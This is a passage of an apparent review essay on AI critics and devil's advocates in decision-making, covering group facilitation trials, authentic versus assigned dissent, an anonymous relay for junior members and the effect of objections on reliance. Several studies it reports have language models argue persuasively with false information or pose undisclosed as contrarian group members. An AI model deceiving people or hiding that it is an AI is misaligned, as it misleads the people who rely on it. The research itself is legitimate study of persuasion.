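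They randomly assigned 46 groups to each of three conditions. One condition had no facilitator, one had a shared facilitator that posted to the whole group, and one gave each member a private facilitator whose messages the others could not see. Groups chatted for at least five minutes, then members voted separately. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A.

### A threshold for speaking

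The facilitator used GPT-5 in two roles, evaluator and generator. When a participant posted a message, the evaluator read the chat and scored each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. Its instructions were to score devil's advocacy higher when members were agreeing quickly without exploring alternatives or raising objections. It was to lower the score if the discussion had just begun, members already disagreed, nobody had made a concrete proposal, or the facilitator had recently played devil's advocate.

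The facilitator spoke only if the highest score was above 70. Suppose three members have just agreed on option C after a few messages, and the evaluator gives 45 to a summary, 60 to a nudge and 85 to devil's advocacy. Because 85 is the highest score and above 70, the generator writes a message of fewer than 75 words that names the current favourite and gives strong reasons for a rival.

Before posting, the system also checked whether anyone had written something while it was preparing its message. If so, it discarded the message and started again. This addressed a problem with the 2024 critic, which took so long to complete its three steps that some of its comments arrived after the group had moved on.

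The facilitator did not have the candidates' ratings and had instructions not to invent any, so it had to argue from what members had told it. It did have the names of the attributes, and the shared version's instructions also listed which member held which attributes. The chair of a real meeting would rarely know so precisely who has the missing information.

### More correct decisions, and more agreement

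Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate. With a private facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same with a shared one. The success rate rose by a factor of 1.73, which is a large change. The published odds ratio is higher, at 2.69 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28, p = 0.022), because it compares the odds of success, which were 26 to 20 with a facilitator and 15 to 31 without one, rather than the success rates. Combining the two facilitated conditions lowers the p-value to 0.009, which is much firmer evidence than the reoffending experiment provides.

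However, facilitated groups were also more likely to reach a unanimous decision of any kind. The published odds ratios for unanimity are 4.11 with private facilitators and 4.75 with a shared one. They correspond to 37 and 38 unanimous groups, compared with 23 without a facilitator, which allows a fuller breakdown:

| Outcome | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
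| All three chose A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Members' votes differed | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Facilitation produced more agreement but hardly changed how often unanimous groups were right (65% without a facilitator, 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one). Devil's advocacy is supposed to stop groups from agreeing too soon, so the summaries are at least as plausible an explanation for the increase in agreement as the objections.

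The facilitator did more than push people to agree, though. The facilitated conditions had 14 or 15 more unanimous groups than the control condition and 11 more correct ones. If the additional unanimous groups had picked a candidate at random, only about five would have been right. A committee that decides by majority vote might still gain less than these figures suggest, because two members may have chosen A in some of the 23 split groups.

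The experiment cannot separate the effect of the objections from that of the other messages. Nearly every participant with a facilitator received a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants in the private condition and 76% in the shared one, while nudges reached 22% and 59%, respectively. Accuracy was the same in both conditions, even though objections reached more participants in the shared one. This hints that the objections were not the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the facilitator objected only in conversations that seemed to need it. To isolate the effect of dissent, researchers would have to give some groups the summaries and nudges without the devil's advocate messages.

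Chat records suggest the facilitator helped in more than one way. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held ratings for candidate A, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private facilitators did not share significantly more of these ratings, but they repeated what everyone already knew about half as often.

Sharing information did not always lead groups to vote unanimously for A, the best option. In 15 of the groups without a facilitator, all three members had seen enough by the end to work out that A was best, but only nine of those groups voted for it unanimously. Ten of 12 such groups with private facilitators did so, as did 13 of 19 with a shared facilitator. These numbers are too small to rank the two kinds of facilitator.

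### More information without better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large comparison, though its facilitator never played devil's advocate. The study asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The members' information sheets contained 30 facts between them. Some groups had a facilitator built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, that posted every 90 seconds to encourage participation and keep track of pros and cons. Others had a human facilitator, a single reminder to share information, or no help.

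Groups with the GPT-4o facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and every member contributed something new in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without help. But only 23% chose the best city, against 31% of groups without help. The four conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups chose the best city (p = 0.42), so this is no evidence that the facilitator did harm. If the groups with the GPT-4o facilitator had added up the positive and negative facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city, so many had the information they needed but chose another city.

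The two experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that the devil's advocate explains their different results. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups, a stricter definition of success and a facilitator that responded to the conversation rather than to a timer. Their task was probably also easier, because participants began with three different favourites and every group therefore had some disagreement to work with, whereas in the city task every member's information sheet favoured the same wrong city.

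That makes the city task a better test of an AI critic, because an outside objection adds the most when all members favour the same wrong option and none has a reason to object. Alsobay and colleagues have released their experimental platform, so other researchers could rerun the task with a devil's advocate.

### Choosing the moment

Córdova and colleagues set their threshold at 70 using a scoring guide and pilot conversations. They did not compare it with other thresholds or with a fixed schedule, so the experiment does not show how much the timing contributed. Other evidence suggests that language models are poor at judging in real time when to speak.

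For *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues recorded 35 group chats about research topics or plans for trips and events. Afterwards, the 89 participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI system could usefully have contributed. For each message, they marked the best point to send it and the stretch of conversation in which it would have been acceptable. The researchers then asked 15 models to place the same messages in the chats.

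When the models could read the whole transcript, they picked a point that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide live, as the conversation unfolded, the rate fell to 19.0%. Nearly all their serious errors in the live task were early: 46.4% of placements came before any participant's acceptable stretch had begun, and 1.0% came after every such stretch had ended. People who had not been in the chats also found the live task hard. Of their placements, 23.7% were ideal and 39.7% were premature. About 93% of the models' written justifications for speaking gave only the message's relevance as a reason, and almost none mentioned waiting.

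These messages supplied facts, and objections may follow somewhat different rules. A fact offered too early distracts the group. An objection may have no target until the group has formed a view, and it comes too late after the vote. The instructions that lowered the evaluator's scores at the start of a discussion guard against the error that Wang and colleagues found most often. A simpler safeguard is for the chair to call on the critic at a fixed point, after a favourite has emerged and before anyone votes.

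*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes workshops in which teams listed the possible benefits and harms of an AI product. Participants preferred to start the interaction with the AI themselves, and used it less while coming up with ideas than while organising them and deciding what to do. The researchers recommend that the AI give only hints in the early stage, and step in uninvited only when a team is stuck on one idea or has run out of ideas. AI help improved the assessments of a companion chatbot but not of a system for allocating kidneys, so good timing may not make up for missing expertise.

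People can also use a model before the meeting. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people reflected on an issue in conversation with an AI system, then discussed it in groups. Their discussions received higher quality ratings than those of control groups (d = 0.31, about a third of a standard deviation). The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38), while one-sided groups did no better than the controls. One-sided groups most need an objection, so private reflection may not replace a challenge in the meeting. The ratings measured the quality of the discussion, not whether anyone reached a better decision.

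### What objections cost a group

In the reoffending experiment, groups with the interactive critic of the adviser were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest of any condition. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a critic. Their discussions were also about 198 words longer. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant debate caused discomfort even where it helped. An organisation that chose between critics by asking participants how the meeting felt would probably drop the only one that improved decisions.

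Some of the irritation came from the critic's repeated arguments and its persistent questions about facts that were not in the defendant's profile. Some participants eventually decided to ignore it. Others thought the case was clear. One participant, told to look beyond a defendant's criminal record, replied that the man had 19 previous offences and there was "no time to rethink". *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a devil's advocate in groups with a junior member (the next section covers hierarchy). One junior participant said that deciding without AI used less energy if the outcome was going to be the same.

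Objections can do more damage when they are made whether or not the group needs them. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed supportive or contrarian AI members in three-person chat groups without telling the 905 human participants. Each AI member had an even chance of posting roughly every 25 seconds, whether or not the group had begun to agree. Compared with all-human groups, groups of two people and one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to speak up. Independent raters scored their discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower.

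One of the three tasks was to rank items by their usefulness after a crash in a frozen wilderness. People who had discussed it with a contrarian AI improved their own answers more than people in all-human groups did. So did people placed with two supportive AI members, which makes it doubtful that disagreement caused the improvement. Disagreement alone may not explain the harm either. The contrarians used more negative and moralising language than people did, and participants recognised AI members as AI only 31% of the time, so many probably thought they were dealing with a difficult person. A critic that sticks to the facts and that everyone knows is a machine might do less harm.

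The facilitator in the hiring experiment objected openly, and only when its score passed the threshold. It caused no measurable discomfort, and participants rated their workload and their group's discussion about the same as people without a facilitator did. They preferred the shared version to the private one on seven of eight questions. The difference was not significant on the remaining question, whether the facilitator had raised useful alternatives or counterarguments (p = 0.057). Some people with private facilitators complained that members were getting different messages.

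## Objections from a machine and dissent from a colleague

When a group openly uses an AI critic, everyone knows that nobody in the room holds the objections it raises. People may be more willing to listen to the objections, since no colleague seems disloyal for raising them, but they may also dismiss them more easily. Psychologists compared authentic dissenters with assigned devil's advocates well before language models existed, and in their experiments authentic dissent usually did more good.

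### The same words from a believer and a role-player

In 1998, Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, began the first of two experiments. Four participants sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose one of eight levels of compensation, the highest of which was over $525,000. Everyone initially chose less than $150,000, as the researchers had expected from a trial run.

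The researchers had written all the messages that participants read in advance. Each participant saw two other people agree with a low figure. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as a personal opinion, or argued for it at the experimenter's request. Both kinds of dissenter made identical arguments.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth reports that people who had faced an authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original position, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

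People might discount an advocate who may not mean what they say. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by varying what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants did not know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the script, and knew that the third agreed with it.

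Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, whose results did not differ. Even when everyone knew the advocate believed the argument, the advocate helped less than someone who made the same argument without being asked.

This is a problem for using AI as a critic, because it suggests that giving a model sincere opinions would not be enough. Nemeth thinks people respond differently to anyone playing a role, partly because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind. An AI critic is always playing a role if the chair has switched it on. The participants also read the dissent as text on a screen, much as they would read a model's objections, so the difference came from what they believed about its source.

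Both experiments measured thoughts and solutions, though, not whether people reached correct decisions. They also compared devil's advocacy with genuine dissent, which a team can't produce on demand. An assigned objection can still be better than none, as Schwenk's meta-analysis found for individuals.

Later experiments combined the two kinds of dissent. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement among members did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to persist with a losing course of action when their members disagreed and one of them also played devil's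 advocate. An AI critic may likewise work best when some members already have doubts, although a chair would most want one when everybody agrees.

### What a model escapes and what it lacks

Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, argue for using a model as devil's advocate because it avoids two problems people have in the role. They cite research showing that human devil's advocates often argue weakly for points they don't believe, and that colleagues may dislike or isolate them for constantly disagreeing.

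The social risk of dissent makes a colleague's objection informative. A junior engineer who risks annoying the boss by questioning a launch date probably thinks the problem is serious. An AI critic takes no such risk, so its objection is a much weaker sign of a serious problem. The engineer can also say what evidence would settle the matter, and will have to answer for the objection later if it delays the launch needlessly.

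Written prompts can provide some of the benefits of an opponent. Han and Martelaro asked 45 design students to redesign a website on which residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work unaided, some read written prompts that guided them through possible conflicts between the people affected, and some received objections from an adversarial AI agent. Both the prompt and agent groups reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than the students who worked unaided. The agent group also generated and discarded more ideas than the prompt group.

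Nemeth gives a similar example in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview by Schlitz. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital has chosen a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. A model could write the memo in a minute, but the staff would then skip the days of thinking that make the exercise worthwhile.

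People can still feel social pressure when they answer a machine. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) describes pairs of people who held a discussion with a prominent AI agent. Some admitted they had challenged it more politely than they would have in private, because their partner was watching.

### Three seniors, one junior and an AI critic

Dissent is riskiest for people whose colleagues have power over them. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether an AI critic could help such people. They randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus, although the researchers eventually paid everyone the same.

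Each group held two 20-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote to team leader and one about which contractor to hire. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the juniors to prove themselves with bold decisions. As intended, seniors tended to prefer the safe option and juniors the risky one.

One of the two discussions had no AI. In the other, half of the groups had a GPT-4o system that posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. The other groups had a system that did the same but also reworded any private messages the junior sent it and posted them as its own.

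The team had described this relay system a year earlier, before testing it. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argued that it would make juniors feel safer by sparing them a direct confrontation. An anonymous suggestion box reveals that somebody disagrees, and in a group of four it is easy to guess who. The relay system mixed the junior's points with its own, so the seniors could not tell that anyone disagreed. They knew the messages came from an AI agent but did not know the private channel existed.

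After each discussion, participants rated their experience, including their psychological safety, on seven-point scales. The researchers also counted each person's messages and characters. The table shows the estimated effects on juniors; asterisks mark p < 0.05 before correction for multiple comparisons.

| Juniors' results | Without AI | Change with counterarguments only | Change with counterarguments and relayed messages |
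|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.57 | −0.01 | −1.40* |
| Feeling marginalised | 2.99 | −0.53* | +0.96* |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.05 | +1.17* | −0.63* |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.85 | +0.89* | −1.08* |
| Own influence | 3.50 | +0.43 | −1.24* |
| Support from teammates | 4.49 | +0.01 | −1.04* |
| Messages sent | 13.78 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Characters typed | 558 | −28 | +130* |

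Juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalised when the AI offered counterarguments, but they did not feel safer. One junior said the AI's persistent arguing made the atmosphere more fluid and led them to reconsider the seniors' point of view.

The relay system had the opposite effect on how juniors felt. Lee and colleagues conclude that it increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors typed about 23% more text without sending more messages, and the increase was not significant after correction. Some of the extra text may have been private messages to the AI. Seniors' ratings hardly changed with the relay system.

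Groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either system improved decisions.

Only 12 juniors used each system, so the size of the effects is uncertain. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, an earlier paper by the same team, tested the counterarguments on 12 groups. The juniors' psychological safety scores with the AI are the same in that paper and the 2026 one to two decimal places, so the two papers probably report on the same groups rather than a replication.

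If so, the two papers together also give a baseline for the juniors who used the relay system. Without AI, the juniors in the counterargument groups averaged 3.67 for psychological safety, and all 24 juniors averaged 4.25. The other 12 must therefore have averaged about 4.83 before falling to 3.17 with the relay system. That is a steep drop, but a group that happens to start high tends to score lower the second time anyway.

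### Why relaying backfired

The seniors saw both systems as an AI that kept raising objections, and they often ignored it. One senior said the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) similarly reports that people were less willing to adopt contributions from partners they believed to be AI.

Lee and colleagues think being ignored hurt juniors only when the ignored opinion was their own. No member of the group lost anything when seniors dismissed a counterargument the AI had generated itself, but a junior whose relayed message was dismissed could not claim it without giving up their anonymity. One junior had expected the AI's backing to win more recognition for their view, and felt "a little intimidated" when it did not.

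The seniors also noticed that the AI's position changed to oppose each new group consensus, which made it look contrarian. A system designed to challenge whatever the majority thinks will tend to do this, and a junior's sincere opinion loses credibility when it appears among such messages.

The relay system was also hard to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to say publicly and what privately, and wait for the AI's next turn. They reported more time pressure than without AI. One complained that the AI had expressed their idea too formally, and another participant wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

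In *Can You Say This for Me?*, Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026) tried a different way of speaking for people, using a virtual character called Bob, whom students in mixed-reality headsets saw sitting at their table. A student could privately choose from points written by a language model, and Bob would say the chosen point aloud during a pause. Everyone knew that someone present had chosen Bob's points, but not who.

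Eight of the 16 students reported using Bob to make a point they had not made aloud, while three reported using an anonymous text board this way (p = 0.0625). Four of Bob's 13 recorded remarks led to related discussion within 20 seconds, and the researchers saw no such discussion after the six posts on the text board. But students did not feel significantly safer with Bob, and one worried that somebody else might take credit for a good idea.

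People may pay more attention to a machine's objections when they know that the objections come from a colleague. But telling them so reveals that somebody in the group disagrees, which the relay system was built to hide. Shen's groups also had no seniors or juniors, so they offer little evidence on whether a boss would listen.

### Whether a machine dissenter lets people stay silent

If a group has an official machine dissenter, members with doubts may leave the objecting to it. Or they may find it easier to speak because they are no longer alone. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, summarised in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), support the second possibility. Participants who faced a unanimous but obviously wrong majority went along with it on about 32% of the critical trials, compared with about 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. Nemeth told Schlitz that a challenger can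 free others from the majority even when the challenger is wrong.

A machine may play this part to some extent. After using the counterargument system, one junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another felt that the AI gave minority opinions a little more power.

These feelings did not lead juniors to say more. They sent about as many messages with the AI's counterarguments as without AI, and typed slightly less. The 95% confidence interval for the change in text runs from about 149 fewer characters to 94 more, against a baseline of 558, so a substantial fall is possible. The amount of text is a poor measure of dissent, since a junior can type a lot while agreeing. A better test would give juniors a specific concern and measure how often they raise it themselves with and without an AI critic.

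The remaining evidence is mixed and comes from individual comments. One of Lee's juniors would keep using the AI for support, but not in place of voicing their own opinions. One of Shen's students had Bob make a point, watched the group take it up and then joined the discussion directly. Participants in *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about support for disabled colleagues, questioned whether AI prompts would help people become better allies or do the work for them. One thought that help might seem inauthentic if the recipient later learned that an AI had prompted it.

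A chair can limit the risk by asking everyone to write their objections before the AI critic posts any, as people in a pre-mortem write before they talk. Lee and colleagues also suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to the AI's objection before the group decides. Seniors could then no longer ignore it, and a junior who agreed with it would have a reason to say so. Their experiment included neither step.

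## Effects on reliance: trusting the recommendation, trusting the objection

A person deciding without colleagues may have to weigh an AI adviser's recommendation against an AI critic's objections. The objections can stop that person from following some wrong recommendations but still make their decisions worse overall, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an adviser recommends approving or rejecting loan applications, and loan officers follow 90% of its right recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones. Adding a critic that objects to every recommendation lowers these rates to 80% and 50%. Over-reliance (following wrong recommendations) falls from 70% to 50%, but under-reliance (rejecting right ones) rises from 10% to 20%.

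| Adviser is right on | Critic | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | No | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| 80 of 100 | Yes | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| 60 of 100 | No | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| 60 of 100 | Yes | 48 | 20 | 68 |

The same critic harms decisions when the adviser is the better one and improves them when it is the worse one. It makes officers reject 10 more of every 100 right recommendations and 20 more of every 100 wrong ones. These effects cancel out when the adviser is right two-thirds of the time, because right recommendations are then twice as common as wrong ones. If objections lower over-reliance by D percentage points and raise under-reliance by U points, the break-even accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is D ÷ (D + U). Objections make decisions worse when the adviser is more accurate than that.

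A critic that objects selectively can do better. Suppose it objects to half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones, and officers treat the recommendations it does not object to as they did before. With the adviser that is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises from 78% to 79.2%. This assumes that officers do not take the critic's silence as approval. If they did, they would follow more of the wrong recommendations it missed.

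### Less over-reliance without better decisions

The trade-off in the example also appears in experiments. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) tested a system that examines a person's own reasoning. In the trial, 402 people recruited online judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on eight features such as age, living area and kitchen quality. The system used a simple statistical model trained on past sales to fill in prewritten sentences. Because it was not a language model, the trial tests the effect of criticism but not of an AI critic's writing.

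The critique works as follows:

1. The participant chooses a price category, selects the features that support it and states how confident they are.
2. The model calculates how confident it would be in that category if it knew only those features.
3. It adds each feature the participant left out. If its confidence changes by more than four percentage points, it brings up the missing feature.
4. It removes each feature the participant selected. If its confidence rises by more than four points, it questions whether that feature supports the answer.
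5. It looks for the best argument for a different category.

In an invented case, a participant puts a house in the high category because of its large living area and good kitchen. The model's confidence in that answer is 60% based on those two features alone, and 45% once the age of the house is included. The system first asks how the age would affect the participant's own confidence, then reports the model's 15-point drop and shows what happened to the prices of similar houses.

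Each participant who received AI help judged ten houses with it, and the model's predictions were right for eight. People who saw these predictions as recommendations followed 67% of the wrong ones and failed to follow 20% of the right ones. Among people who received critiques instead, the figures were 54% and 28%. Both differences were statistically significant.

Over ten houses, the critiques therefore made people lose about 0.6 of a correct answer and gain at most about 0.25. The gain may be smaller because someone who avoids one wrong category can still choose another. People who received recommendations were significantly more accurate than people without AI help, but people who received critiques were not. The difference in accuracy between the recommendation and critique groups was not significant.

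The system never showed its predictions to the people it criticised. For them, over-reliance meant choosing the same wrong category as a prediction they had not seen, so some of the reduction may have come from hiding the prediction rather than from the criticism. A third group saw evidence for and against every category, also without the prediction. When these people initially disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 39% of the time, compared with 24% for people who received critiques. Criticism therefore seems to have made people less likely to adopt the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

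Participants rated the critiques as more mentally demanding than recommendations (3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.33), and 75 of the 102 who stated a view would have preferred a plain recommendation. One said the system had made them doubt their answers more. Over-reliance fell significantly only among people who knew something about the property market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. Tian and colleagues made these comparisons in small subgroups, so the results are weak grounds for deciding who should use such a system.

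In an earlier trial with a more literal devil's advocate, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Beyond Recommender*) had 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. The devil's advocate highlighted words that counted against the person's first choice and suggested another category, even when the AI system agreed with the person. It too relied on word highlighting rather than arguments from a language model.

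People had sorted about 80% of these items correctly in a pilot. The researchers gave some participants help from a system that was right 90% of the time and others from one that was right 65% of the time, and told them which they had. With the stronger system, people who faced the devil's advocate were significantly less accurate than people who received recommendations. With the weaker system, the devil's advocate group over-relied less than the recommendation group but was not significantly more accurate. This fits the worked example, in which a critic that always objects makes almost no difference when the adviser is right 65% of the time.

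With the weaker system, people who saw evidence for and against each category were the most accurate, but they were significantly more accurate only than people who faced the devil's advocate. The trial had just over 20 people in each condition, so it could have missed modest differences in accuracy. A weak system is also likely to produce weak objections, a problem the worked example ignores. An organisation that adds a devil's advocate because it distrusts its adviser should therefore not use the same model for both.

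### An early test of arguments on both sides

Language models can also generate arguments against their own answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They showed participants claims that people had written to fool fact-checkers, half of which were true. Some participants read the model's verdict with an explanation, while others read one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false. Each group had 16 participants, and each participant judged 20 claims.

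When the model's verdict was wrong, 35% of the people who saw the one-sided explanation judged the claim correctly, compared with 49% of those who saw only the claim. Opposing arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% in these cases, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right.

These are true-or-false decisions, so the break-even formula applies directly:

| Change in what people saw | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | AI system's accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
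|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues: critique instead of recommendation | 67% → 54% | 20% → 28% | 80% | At most 62% |
| Si and colleagues: arguments on both sides instead of one | 65% → 44% | 13% → 27% | 78% | 60% |

In both experiments, the AI system was too accurate for the change to improve overall accuracy. For Si's participants, the figures imply a loss of about six percentage points. The break-even points are rough, especially with groups of 16, but they suggest that indiscriminate criticism helps only when an adviser is wrong on at least roughly two decisions in five.

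Some of Si's participants identified the right answer because the model argued badly for the wrong one. Sometimes both arguments reached the same conclusion, even though the researchers had asked for opposite ones. In other cases the model made up a fact. To support a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in career wins, when he was actually fifth. A newer model might make fewer of these mistakes, which would make its wrong arguments harder to recognise.

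None of these trials gave the same person both a recommendation and a separate set of objections to it. The experiment on reoffending predictions did so with groups and found no significant fall in reliance on wrong advice. The closest test with individuals is a pilot reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). In it, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about difficult two-choice problems, and half of them also saw arguments for both answers. That half got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who only questioned the model. Each person answered just four questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The model alone got 75% right.

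### Deferring when one does not know

People using an AI model can outperform it even if they cannot tell when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest this happened in an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. The people had appeared to succeed by cross-examining the model.

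Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered wrongly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. The researchers think many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not show that questioning the model did harm.

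Deferring to a model can work well, as an invented example shows. A person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the other 60, getting 70 right on average. A model gets 75 right, with its mistakes spread evenly. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the rest, they get 40 + 45 = 85 right. They beat the model by 10 because they correct its mistakes on the questions they already knew. Once models make mistakes only on questions the person cannot answer, the person can no longer improve on the model's score in this way.

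When an adviser recommends an option and an AI critic attacks it, users can't choose between the two simply by deferring. Someone who doesn't know enough to judge the recommendation usually can't judge the objection either. They may just trust the critic instead, and if the critic always objects, they will abandon good recommendations along with bad ones.

People sometimes don't know the answer, but access to an AI system seems to make them less willing to say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people without access to AI withheld judgement in 36% of responses in one experiment and 44% in another. When people could ask an AI system for advice, they almost never withheld judgement, even in the experiment where every answer it gave was wrong. In a further experiment, participants won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong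 one and neither won nor lost for withholding judgement. They still almost never withheld judgement when AI advice was available. These experiments tested AI as an adviser, so it remains untested whether an AI critic would make people more willing to admit uncertainty or just give them another answer to adopt.

### When the objection is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people respond to a wrong AI critic. The participants, all US undergraduates, answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers decided in advance which answer the model would defend and instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, using false information if necessary.

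The third experiment had 420 participants. To establish a track record, the model defended either the right answer in all of the first four discussions or the wrong answer in all of them, and it agreed with the participant's own answer in two of the four. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others did not. In the fifth discussion, the model always argued against the correct answer that the participant had given with the most confidence, 95% on average. For comparison, some participants received only a one-line message naming the answer the model was defending, without any arguments.

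The table shows how many gave up their correct answer on the fifth question:

| Feedback after each question | Model's record | After a conversation | After a one-line message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% gave in after a conversation and 17% after a one-line message, so the arguments had a large effect even though they supported a wrong answer. Participants became warier of a bad model only if they had learned that its earlier answers were wrong. A good record also carried a risk, since two-thirds of the people who had seen the model proved right four times followed it when it was wrong.

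Jones and colleagues came close to testing a critic, because arguing against one of two answers amounts to recommending the other. But their instructions presented the model as a source of advice and did not mention that it had to defend an assigned answer. A user who asks for objections knows that the model would object to either answer, and might discount what it writes. The study did not test how much that knowledge would help.

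People had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first discussion of the first two experiments, which concerned questions they felt sure about, participants who disagreed with the model gave in 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they felt least sure about, they were just as likely to give in to false arguments as to true ones, which is a problem for anyone who consults a critic because they are unsure. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth when models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans.

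A critic that persuades equally well whether it is right or wrong does most harm to people who are usually right. If someone has judged 90 of 100 cases correctly and a critic talks them out of a fifth of their answers, regardless of which are right, they lose 18 correct answers and gain at most two. If they had judged only 50 correctly, the gains and losses would cancel out. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model argued against every final answer and won 79% of the time, yet accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 47%.

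In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested a language model as a critic of people's own judgements. They asked 130 people in Japan about two moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, either by pulling a switch to divert a runaway trolley or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants then read a counterargument from ChatGPT that used reasons and avoided emotional appeals. Afterwards, 32% reversed their judgement about the switch and 37% about the footbridge.

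People who had been less confident, or had found the dilemma harder, were more likely to change their minds. General trust in AI did not predict who would. Among older participants, those with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to side with ChatGPT about the footbridge. Every participant read a counterargument, so some may have changed their minds because they had to answer again. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the reversals show that a critic can influence people but not whether it leads them to wrong answers.

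The seniors in the previous section often ignored an AI critic, but someone considering a factual question alone may be more receptive. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants accepted the language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The two settings differ in other ways too, but the seniors' reaction doesn't guarantee that a lone user will be sceptical.

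### Knowing that the source has an interest

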